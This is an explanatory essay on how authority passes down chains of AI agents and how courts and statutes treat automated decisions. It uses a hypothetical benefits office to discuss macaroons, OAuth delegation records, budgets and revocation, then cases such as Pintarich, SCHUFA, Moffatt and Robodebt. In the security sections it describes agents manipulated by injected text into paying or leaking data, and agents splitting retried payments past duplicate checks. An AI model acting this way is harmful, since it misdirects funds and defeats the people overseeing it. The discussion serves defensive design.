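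*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes calculating each scope from the previous one:

scope of the new agent = scope of its grantor ∩ scope of its role

The symbol "∩" means that only actions in both sets are allowed. The hardship agent may order payments, but the income checker can't, because its role doesn't include them. The surrounding infrastructure calculates the allowed actions, so a manipulated agent can't widen its own scope.

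*L3M* (2026) describes a system whose agents can create further agents. If an agent requests more authority for its child than it holds itself, the system refuses the request rather than trimming it. Computer-checked proofs show that these checks work at each step. However, agents further down the chain can still exceed the original recorded grant, because a child also receives access to some of its parent's items that the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. The final proof about the whole chain has to allow for these items. The hardship office would have the same problem if the income checker needed the hardship agent's working notes, which did not exist when the officer signed her grant.

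### Credentials that can only get narrower

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential whose construction enforces attenuation. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition, called a caveat, before passing it on, but can't remove one. The method uses a function, H below, that turns a secret and a piece of text into a code from which nobody can recover the secret.

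```
s0 = H(payment system's secret key, "grant 812")
s1 = H(s0, "amount is at most $2,000")
s2 = H(s1, "amount is at most $800")
s3 = H(s2, "applicant is 417")
```

The payment system gives the officer the $2,000 caveat and the code s1. She adds the $800 caveat, calculates s2 and passes both caveats and s2 to the hardship agent, which adds the last caveat in the same way. The payment agent receives all three caveats and s3. When the payment agent orders a payment, the payment system repeats the calculation from its own secret key. It pays if the result is s3 and the order meets all three caveats.

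The payment agent can't drop the caveat about applicant 417, because it would need s2, which it can't recover from s3. Adding "amount is at most $5,000" would not raise the limit, because the $800 caveat would still apply. The officer and her agents can also narrow the grant without contacting the payment system, which is useful when agents create other agents many times a minute.

The blog Hacking, Distributed (2014) describes macaroons as bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The codes also don't show who added a caveat. If applicant 417 asks who set the $800 limit, the macaroon alone won't show whether it was the officer or the agent.

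### The confused deputy

Agents often have their own authority as well as authority that others pass to them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the danger of mixing the two with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change this file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

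A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. In the hardship office, the income checker may be able to read anyone's tax records. Suppose a trainee, who is allowed to see only her own cases, asks it about her neighbour. If the tax system verifies only the checker's credential, it will release the record. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which combine the name of a thing with the right to use it. The trainee would then have to pass on her own right to see the neighbour's record, which she doesn't have.

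AI agents are easier to confuse than a compiler, because any text they read may influence them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey of identity standards, points out that OAuth can confirm an agent's token but can't stop an attacker's text from directing the agent at the wrong target. The survey also criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, because an agent that logs in to a server gains access to every tool there.

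Narrow grants reduce the damage. If the payment agent holds only the macaroon above, the false statement in applicant 417's letter could get her at most $800 and couldn't make the agent pay anyone else.

### Recording who set each limit

OAuth has the opposite weakness to macaroons, because it can record the actors but not the limits they set. The "act" field that identifies the officer's agent can contain another "act" field, and so on:

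```
"sub":   "officer-12",
"act":   { "sub": "payment-agent-7",
           "act": { "sub": "hardship-agent-3" } },
"scope": "approve-payment-max-800"
```

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It identifies three gaps in this record. The record contains only the final scope, so the payment system can't check whether an agent along the way narrowed or widened the authority it received. The login server writes the whole record and the delegating agents sign nothing, so there is no independent evidence that they agreed. There is also no procedure for pausing to ask the officer before her agent brings in another agent.

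The draft adds a list with one entry for each delegation. Each entry records the grantor, the recipient and the time, and is signed by the login server. It can also include the limits at that step and the delegating agent's signature. If both the server and the agent sign, someone who takes over the server can't invent a delegation, and the agent's operator can't easily deny a real one. The server must reject any attempt to widen the scope. It can also pause to ask the officer for approval, for example when her agent first delegates to an unfamiliar agent.

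Much of this is optional, however. The draft recommends but does not require the delegating agent's signature, and an entry may omit the limits and rely on the token's general scope. An office could therefore follow the draft and still have little evidence of what authority each agent passed on. An agent's signature also proves less than a person's, because a manipulated agent can still sign.

The draft covers only chains that run in a single line, and leaves for future work those in which several paths meet at one agent. Employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta wrote the draft and submitted it as individuals. The June version has no formal standing in the IETF and expires on 8 December 2026.

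### Thirty valid grants, one broken limit

A chain can pass all these checks and still overspend. Suppose the hardship agent divides a day's applications among thirty sub-agents and lets each spend up to $2,000. Every grant is within the officer's limit and has the right signatures. If each sub-agent spends its full $2,000, the total is $60,000, which is $10,000 over the office's daily limit.

Attenuation can't prevent this because it compares one grant with another, while the daily total depends on every payment so far. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, explicitly treats the budget in a token as a ceiling for that token alone. Whoever runs the agents has to track total spending.

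The office could divide the money in advance. Thirty equal shares would be about $1,667 each, so no sub-agent could make a maximum payment, and those with small cases would leave money unused. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that agents need separate shares of some kind if they must keep spending while out of contact with one another.

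If sub-agents can stay in contact, they can draw on a single balance. But suppose the office has spent $48,000 of a $50,000 limit and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Both see $2,000 left, each pays out that amount, and the total reaches $52,000.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes atomic reservation to stop simultaneous requests from overspending a shared balance. The system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. In the paper's example, two requests for $4,000 arrive together when $5,000 is left. The ledger processes them one at a time, so the first succeeds and the second fails. The system then issues a single-use credential for the approved payment, which stops working if anyone changes the amount or the recipient. The authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the design, and they report no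 test of it.

With such a ledger, the office would make twenty-five of the thirty payments and block five. If the ledger takes requests in order of arrival, a family could miss out because its sub-agent took a few seconds longer to read a payslip. The office could give priority to applicants whose rent is due soonest, but someone would have to decide this and write it into the system.

Lost messages can also cause overspending. Zhu and Wang describe a sequence that would work like this in the hardship office. Two sub-agents each hold $2,000 of the last $4,000. The second spends its share. The first orders a payment, but the reply never arrives, so the controlling software treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the pool. The second sub-agent spends that money too. The first payment then goes through, and the office has spent $6,000 when it had only $4,000.

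Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened, however long that takes. In tests that simulated crashes and repeated or late messages, spending stayed within budget. But some money may remain locked when applicants need it.

Retries are also harder to control with AI agents. Ordinary software repeats a failed request with the same identifier, so the payment system can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI agent may instead change its plan. If an $800 payment appears to fail, the agent might send two $400 payments, and neither would match the original.

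### Withdrawing authority while agents are working

Suppose the director revokes the hardship agent's authority after learning that it has been misreading payslips. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why the agent may still be acting despite several signs that it has stopped.

| What the director sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The agent's system accepts her request to cancel | Work that the agent passed to others continues |
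| The login server revokes the agent's token | Other systems honour tokens derived from it, or finish orders they have already accepted |
| The agent's program closes | A payment waiting in a queue goes out |

Zhu and Wang's solution is to end the authority centrally, place a block at every system that can act on it, and account for every message in transit. In a handful of test runs, cancelling the task or ending the authority centrally did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but adding the blocks did. If a system fails to report back, the result counts as "indeterminate", so the director would know not to assume yet that the payments had stopped.

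Delivering a revocation notice doesn't guarantee that the old authority stops being used. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) considers authority stored at eight gateways, the points where agents reach their tools. Two receivers are each responsible for four gateways. Even after both receivers get the notice, four of the gateways can go on using the old authority.

Delaying an agent's action gives its owner time to revoke the agent's authority before the action takes effect. Ramil and colleagues describe a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, which records transactions in successive blocks. The trade must wait 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 to become final. If the owner revokes the agent's authority 5 blocks after the agent submits the trade, the revocation becomes final around block 25 and the trade fails. If she waits until block 50, she will probably be too late, because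 the revocation won't be final until around block 70.

The hardship office could do the same by holding each payment for ten minutes. If a revocation takes two minutes to reach every system, the director can stop any payment that an agent ordered less than eight minutes ago. The delay matters little to someone whose rent is due in nine days. But a delay can't help with everything an agent does. Zhou and Zhang note that revocation can't recall information that has already reached its recipient, so revoking the income checker's authority won't retrieve a bank statement it has already sent to the data company.

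### When an agent has more than one grantor

Suppose the income checker also works for a housing agent. If the director withdraws the hardship agent's grant to the checker, should the checker stop? Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, say it should keep its authority if another valid path leads to it. They define the agents that should lose authority as

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where G is the network of grants and e is the withdrawn one. In other words, list every agent that authority reaches, delete the withdrawn grant and list them again. Any agent missing from the second list loses its authority.

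Simpler methods revoke either too much authority or too little. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant would stop the checker's work for the housing agent. Searching only the office's own systems could miss the data company's agent, even if all its authority came through the withdrawn grant. Of 25 test cases built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agent workflows, 13 included an agent with several grantors.

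If the director withdraws both agents' grants to the checker at the same time, the checker should lose its authority. But a system that considers each withdrawal separately will find a valid path through the other agent's grant each time and leave the checker running.

This definition assumes that one path is enough. If the office requires both an officer and an agent to approve each payment, losing either approval should stop the payment. When work is already in progress, the checker might finish a job for the hardship agent under the housing agent's grant. Zhu and Wang would allow this only if the housing agent's grant covers that job on its own and the system records the switch.

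### What is in use

The April survey found that no deployed protocol could prove which person authorised an agent's action three or four steps down a chain. Otsuka and colleagues give two main reasons: no widely used token format carries a chain that others can verify, and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If the office writes "approve-payment-max-800" and the data company writes "finance-standard", software can't tell which is narrower.

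*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) proposes a framework for limiting delegated authority in an institution that controls its own access system. It treats a delegation as a kind of contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", that the system checks whenever the agent acts. An action must satisfy both these conditions and the institution's existing rules. If the office already blocks the officer from her relatives' files, her agent could inherit that restriction without anyone rewriting it. The paper supports the framework with proofs and speed tests on large artificial examples. The framework would be harder to apply between the office and the data company, which would first have to agree on what their rules mean and whose records to trust.

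Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone won't close the gaps they found. That seems too pessimistic for delegation chains. Macaroons offered a way to enforce narrowing in 2014, and the IETF draft offers a format for signed records. The main remaining gap is that organisations haven't agreed to use the same methods.

That agreement still seemed to be missing in November. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and A2A (a standard for communication between agents) cover authentication and broad scopes, while the finer controls come from separate research systems. Researchers are still proposing ways to test such controls. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a test in which two agents may each book one flight from a budget that covers only one. A system passes if exactly one booking goes through, whatever order the requests arrive in.

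### What a perfect chain proves

Suppose the hardship office solves all these problems, and an auditor examines an $800 payment to applicant 417. She can trace it from the director to the officer, the hardship agent and the payment agent, with a signature and a limit at each step. She can confirm that no agent exceeded its authority, that nobody had revoked that authority, and that the office stayed within its $50,000 limit. If the payment was wrong, a tribunal will know whom to question.

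The chain can't show that the officer was wise to let an agent decide what was "unreasonable". Someone may have deceived her into signing the grant, and Blackburn and colleagues list deception and collusion among the risks that their system can't eliminate.

The chain also does not show that the payment served the statute's purpose. Otsuka and colleagues describe a manipulated agent that steals data from a database it has permission to use. Every proof of the agent's authority is correct, because none of them concerns why it acted.

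Wrongful refusals are even harder to catch this way, because spending limits apply only when money leaves the account. If the hardship agent has permission to send refusals, it could refuse all three hundred applicants in one morning without exceeding any limit, and the record of its authority would contain no errors.

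## What statutes and courts say about who decided

The record of grants behind the $800 payment to applicant 417 shows whose authority each agent used. Statutes and courts differ on whether such a payment is legally the officer's decision, the director's or nobody's.

### Officials who act as the minister

Statutes often give a minister a power that hundreds of officials then use. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal explained why this is lawful. The wartime government had requisitioned a food factory under regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had considered the matter and signed the notice. The owners objected that the Commissioners themselves had never considered the factory.

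The court rejected the objection. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so officials must be able to act for them. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister must answer in Parliament for that decision and for giving important work to someone too junior.

Both parts of this reasoning seem to fit software. No minister could process a benefit system's claims by hand, and Parliament can criticise a minister for choosing a bad program as easily as for choosing a bad official. But in Carltona an official had thought about the factory, and the court attributed that official's judgement to the minister. Its reasoning does not show that a minister has made a judgement when no person made one.

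The principle has limits even when the delegate is a person. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The law let any of several ministers sign a detention order, but the court held that the Secretary of State had to consider personally whether detention was justified. Adams's order was properly signed, but a junior minister had dealt with his case instead of the Secretary of State.

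### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian case tested the legal effect of a computer-generated letter. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a system that generated letters from a template. The resulting letter offered to accept about A$839,000, described as including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

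In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so the tax office had not decided to cancel it, even though the letter expressed that conclusion.

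Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, sometimes without human thought at any stage. He also considered it unfair to let an agency send someone what looks like a decision and then disown it because of what did or did not happen inside the agency, which the recipient has no way of knowing.

The majority's view is reasonable for a clerical error, but it produces odd results when software does the work routinely. If the hardship agent refuses an application and no officer looks at it, the office may not have refused the applicant under the majority's test. She might ask a court to make the office decide, but she would have trouble appealing against a refusal that does not legally exist. The office could also stand by the outputs it liked and call the rest mistakes. Kerr's approach prevents this, but it would also make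 it harder for an agency to correct a real error.

### Deeming provisions

A legislature can avoid this problem by enacting a deeming provision. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, report in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that Australian statutes contained 46 provisions of this general kind by 2024. They say parliament added them piecemeal, many without any safeguards.

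A deeming provision has much the same legal effect as *Carltona*, but it doesn't require an official, or even a computer, to have considered the case. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, who can ask the agency that runs it to reassess their plans. Under one of the changes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the law treats a request as refused if the agency hasn't decided on it within 90 days.

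Nobody has judged that request, but the deemed refusal lets the participant seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely. Deeming gives people a decision to challenge and someone to challenge over it. Whether anyone has exercised judgement depends on what else the statute requires.

### Automation in the disability scheme

The same legislation contains one of the most detailed deeming provisions for software. InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) reports that the Senate approved the legislation by 28 votes to 12. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and it became law the next day. The government's list of final Senate amendments includes none on automation, so the automation provisions probably became law as the government described them in July.

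The statute lets the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency arrange, in writing, for programs to take "administrative action". This includes making or refusing to make all or part of a decision, and actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the law treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action "for all purposes". A court therefore does not need to look for a mental process, as the judges in *Pintarich* did without finding one.

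"Forming a state of mind" is usually simpler than it sounds. For example, the agency can pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it meets certain requirements, such as arriving on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a program can check whether the claim arrived on time by comparing two dates.

The chief executive must first make a public "standard operating procedure instrument" for anything involving discretion or judgement. The instrument lists circumstances and fixes the outcome for each. In the department's illustration, the answer is always yes if any of circumstances A to D is present and always no if any of E to H is. A person decides every other case. The instrument might, for example, provide for approving a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

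The hardship office could write a similar instrument:

| What the program finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Income below $1,200 last month and rent overdue | The program pays |
| The applicant has already received the maximum | The program refuses |
| Anything else | An officer decides |

The case of the woman who earned $1,450 before her employer closed would go to an officer. Under this procedure, an AI agent could not decide case by case what "unreasonable" means, because the instrument has to fix the outcome beforehand.

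The department therefore has some grounds for saying that truly discretionary cases stay with people. The chief executive does exercise judgement, but only once for a whole class of cases, when making the instrument. This is a significant change, because courts have traditionally told officials with discretion not to apply a policy so rigidly that they ignore individual circumstances. The instrument has to specify circumstances in which the answer will always be the same, so someone with an unusual reason for an exception may find that nobody considered it.

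The boundary between objective and subjective circumstances may also move. The chief executive must be satisfied that each circumstance is objective enough for a program to establish. In the past, such a circumstance might have been a date or an amount. A language model can now read a letter and report that an employer has closed, and a chief executive might accept this as objective. The model's reading of the letter would then determine which outcome applied, although the model still couldn't choose the outcome itself.

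### The government's reasons and the safeguards

The main practical argument is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, many of them already with software, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says it could not process them by hand. If each officer could check 70 claims a day, the rate in the hardship office, the agency would need more than 9,400 officers for this work alone.

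The Act allows automation under four sections, mostly for claims, payments and maximum prices, but also for sorting the supports in a plan into standard groups. The department says it left out sections where it had not yet worked out how automation would operate. It is considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency, and the minister can add more sections.

The safeguards are real, but most have a notable limit.

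| Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|
| The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the law allows | Failing to take them does not by itself make the program's actions invalid |
| If the law already requires a notice of an action, the notice must reveal that a program took it | Leaving this out does not make the action invalid, and the agency need not send any extra notices |
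| The chief executive must publish a proposed instrument seven days before making it | Parliament cannot veto the instrument |
| The annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the chief executive found wrong or replaced | It need not give numbers |
| The minister needs an instrument that parliament can veto to open further sections to automation | Where judgement is involved, the minister need only be satisfied that automation is "appropriate" |

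The department defends the first two limits by saying that participants need certainty. If one missed test could invalidate every payment the software had made, thousands of people might not know whether they could keep their money or their carers. A court can still review an action and find it unlawful for another reason. But the limits mean that the duty to supervise the software gives a participant little help with her own case. Even if she showed that nobody had tested the program properly, the refusal she received could still be valid.

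### Correcting the program

The chief executive can replace a program's action with a different one if satisfied that the first was not "correct or preferable". The replacement can take effect from the date of the original, so if the program wrongly rejected a participant's claim, the claim can be approved from that date. The Migration Act allows a minister to replace a computer's faulty decision only with one more favourable to the applicant. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing mentions no such restriction for the NDIS, although it expects the chief executive to consider whether backdating would harm the person.

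Only the chief executive can use this power. The department wants responsibility for automation to stay with the chief executive, and these are the only powers that the Act expressly stops the chief executive from delegating. Brennan and colleagues expect this to cause a bottleneck. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 66 errors a day. At six minutes each, the chief executive would need more than six and a half hours a day to deal with them, even if staff had prepared every file.

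This arrangement is the opposite of the one in *Carltona*, where the English court let officials act for the minister because one person could not do everything. Under the Australian provisions, a program does the routine work in the chief executive's name, and only the chief executive can use the special power to correct it. The chief executive does not have to consider a request to use that power, so Brennan and colleagues compare the participant to a "supplicant". They would let ordinary officers replace wrong decisions before the harm spreads.

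The government says that participants keep their existing rights of review whether a person or a program acted. So Weisenberger's (2026) claim in *Robodebt encore?* that the legislation removes the right of appeal is too broad as an account of the automation provisions. Brennan and colleagues noticed in May that the chief executive might be unable to review the program's decisions, because they count as the chief executive's own and the Act stops people from reviewing their own decisions. The July memorandum describes a clause that lets the chief executive review them.

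The way the agency will set participants' budgets is a more serious worry. According to Brennan and colleagues, the government planned to treat each person's needs assessment as an input to the plan, so nobody could appeal against the assessment itself. The tribunal could order a new assessment but could no longer change the plan directly. In 2024–25 the agency's decision changed in 73 percent of the cases people took to the tribunal. This suggests that the tribunal's power matters, although the figure isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case.

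### Decisions that fall outside the safeguards

Brennan and colleagues call the clause on discretion "radical" and know of no precedent for it in Australian law. They would generally ban automated discretion unless it clearly benefits the person affected. In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, People with Disability Australia (2026) asked parliament to prohibit automated decision-making.

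The exception for beneficial decisions is a sensible compromise, because people rarely need a hearing when a program pays them quickly but may need one badly when it refuses them. Brennan and colleagues noted that every example of automation in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised version adds the automatic approval of low-cost equipment, but the Act allows both automatic rejections and approvals.

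Their most important objection concerns decisions that a person formally makes. The Act's safeguards apply when a program acts under one of the chief executive's arrangements. According to the government, a program that only helps an official decide generally needs no such arrangement. If so, using it would not trigger the duties to publish an instrument or tell the participant about the software.

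The agency plans to assess support needs with a tool called I-CAN. Under the model announced in 2025, a trained assessor would interview the participant, and the tool would generate a funding plan. Staff could no longer change that plan and could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson said this was not an automated system because people would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

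If an official must accept the program's answer, adding the official changes little except who signs. The law would be stronger if its safeguards depended on who could change the result.

A general law could set such a test for every agency. The royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024. By the end of May 2026, the government had published no report or recommendations from that consultation. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, put forward her own bill in September, but such bills seldom become law in Australia without the government's support.

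The NDIS legislation requires an independent review of its effects. The memorandum links this requirement to a review due to begin in October 2027, while the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives the year as 2029. The reviewers must examine people's rights to review and appeal, but the list of required subjects does not mention automation.

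### Scores that count as decisions

European law has a test closer to the one Brennan and colleagues want. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

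In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions.

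The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant would have been left without an explanation of the score, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing.

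*SCHUFA* and *Pintarich* apply different tests for whether a decision was made. In *Pintarich*, the Australian judges held that a letter announcing an outcome was not a decision, because nobody had thought about the outcome. The European judges in *SCHUFA* treated a credit score as a decision because it largely determined what happened next, even though it did not state an outcome. The European approach is better suited to authority drift, since it lets a court ask who had practical control even if an organisation's formal procedures have not changed.

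It also requires evidence that few applicants have. Suppose the hardship agent scores each application and an officer signs every decision. If officers follow the score in 299 cases out of 300, a court might well treat the score as the decision. If they depart from it in 60 of the 300, that conclusion is less obvious. An applicant sees only her own letter, so she can't tell how often officers follow the score.

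A later ruling makes it easier to find out how software reached a result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A court or regulator can weigh any claim to trade secrecy against her rights.

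Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many more significant decisions to be made without human involvement. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Those limits would affect a hardship office whose applicants often explain that they are ill.

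The Act replaces "solely" automated decisions with a clearer test, under which a decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. If an officer clicks "approve" without reading the file, that should not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act also gives a minister another deeming power, to declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. A minister could use it to stop organisations from relying on token reviews, or to approve a kind of review that achieves little.

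In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that it lists when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, so a bank would no longer have to show that its staff couldn't assess a loan. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree to the change. A public office acting under a statute would gain little from the part about contracts.

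### Software that makes contracts

Private law has long dealt with delegated decisions. If a shop owner tells an employee to buy up to $5,000 of stock, the employee has actual authority to do so. If the owner then lowers the limit to $1,000 without telling a supplier who has always dealt with the employee, the supplier may still be able to hold the owner to a $3,000 order. The employee has apparent authority, because the owner's conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe the old limit still applied.

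These rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, when a tenant's AI agent buys a heater, the order is hers, much as if she had typed it, and the software isn't legally her agent.

Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act reaches a similar result for contracts. Two programs can form a contract for their users even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. The judges in *Pintarich* required a mental process for a public official's decision. The US rule doesn't require one for a sale, probably because automated trade would be impossible if either side could cancel an order by proving that no one had thought about it.

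Courts sometimes need to establish a state of mind even when software made the decision. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange caused one party's trading program to sell currency to another's at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the seller must have known they rested on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the software. It found that he had not known such a mistake would occur, and it ruled against the exchange.

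That method works for a fixed rule system, which does what its programmer told it to. It works less well for an AI agent, because the people who trained the model never considered the trade, and the user may have written only "get me a good price". Either the court can learn very little from their state of mind at the time, or it has to attribute the agent's own reasoning to somebody.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned whether a company was responsible for its chatbot's advice. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site stated that the discount could not be claimed after travel. When he asked for the discount, the airline refused and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements.

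The tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. This was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

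Moffatt and Pintarich each relied on an automated message that did not express what the organisation wanted, but only Moffatt won. This is partly because he sued for careless advice, so the tribunal didn't need to find that anyone had decided to give him a discount. Courts are also reluctant to let a mistaken promise change what a public body may lawfully do. If the hardship office's chatbot promises someone $3,000, an argument like Moffatt's can't simply remove the statute's $2,000 limit.

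### Who pays when nobody was careless

*Moffatt* was easy in one respect, because the company that ran the chatbot also held the customer's money. Suppose instead that a small firm hires out an AI agent built on another company's model, and the agent signs a ruinous contract for a client. The contract may bind the client. If the firm tested the agent carefully, the client can't easily show negligence. The model's developer may not have known about the task and may have excluded liability in its terms.

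Making developers liable without proof of carelessness would close only part of this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective software, but not for purely financial losses, such as those from a bad contract or a wrongly refused benefit.

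The law paper *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". People would own it and AI systems would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. An injured person would not have to work out which copy of which model had acted, because the registered A-corp would be responsible. *How to Count AIs* also argues that AI systems managing an A-corp's money would have a reason to keep out any system that might waste it.

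Registration would make it much easier to find a defendant. Compensation would still depend on what the A-corp owned. Unless the law also required insurance or minimum capital, someone could give it $1,000 and let it take risks that could cause millions in losses. Schmitz and Bryson's objection to penalising software applies here too.

An A-corp would suit a trading business better than a public office. If the hardship office hired one to decide applications, a woman it wrongly refused could perhaps recover her $2,000 from the A-corp. She would still need an official with the power to reopen her case, because the A-corp would have no public authority of its own.

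## Public programmes where automated decisions went wrong

An official's power to reopen a case helps only if the official is willing to use it. In three public programmes, agencies used software to accuse people of taking benefits they weren't owed, and the officials who could have stopped this acted only after it had done serious harm. Inquiries, audits and judgments have since reconstructed much of what happened. Robodebt in Australia and Michigan's unemployment system relied on automated rules, while the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases. None of the three used AI agents.

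### Robodebt

Many Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by taking people's income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the period it covered. It then compared the result with the earnings people had reported. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, calls this method income averaging in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

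Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Real earnings each fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
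| Averaged earnings each fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None | $50 |

The calculation produces an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. An expert who examined the method for a later public inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

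The department told people to explain the difference between the two figures, and if they didn't provide enough information, it decided that they owed the money. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists. The department could have used averaging only to pick out cases for an officer to investigate. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might have needed payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. The department collected the debts by reducing people's benefits, taking their tax refunds and recovering money from their bank accounts.

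Beach reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

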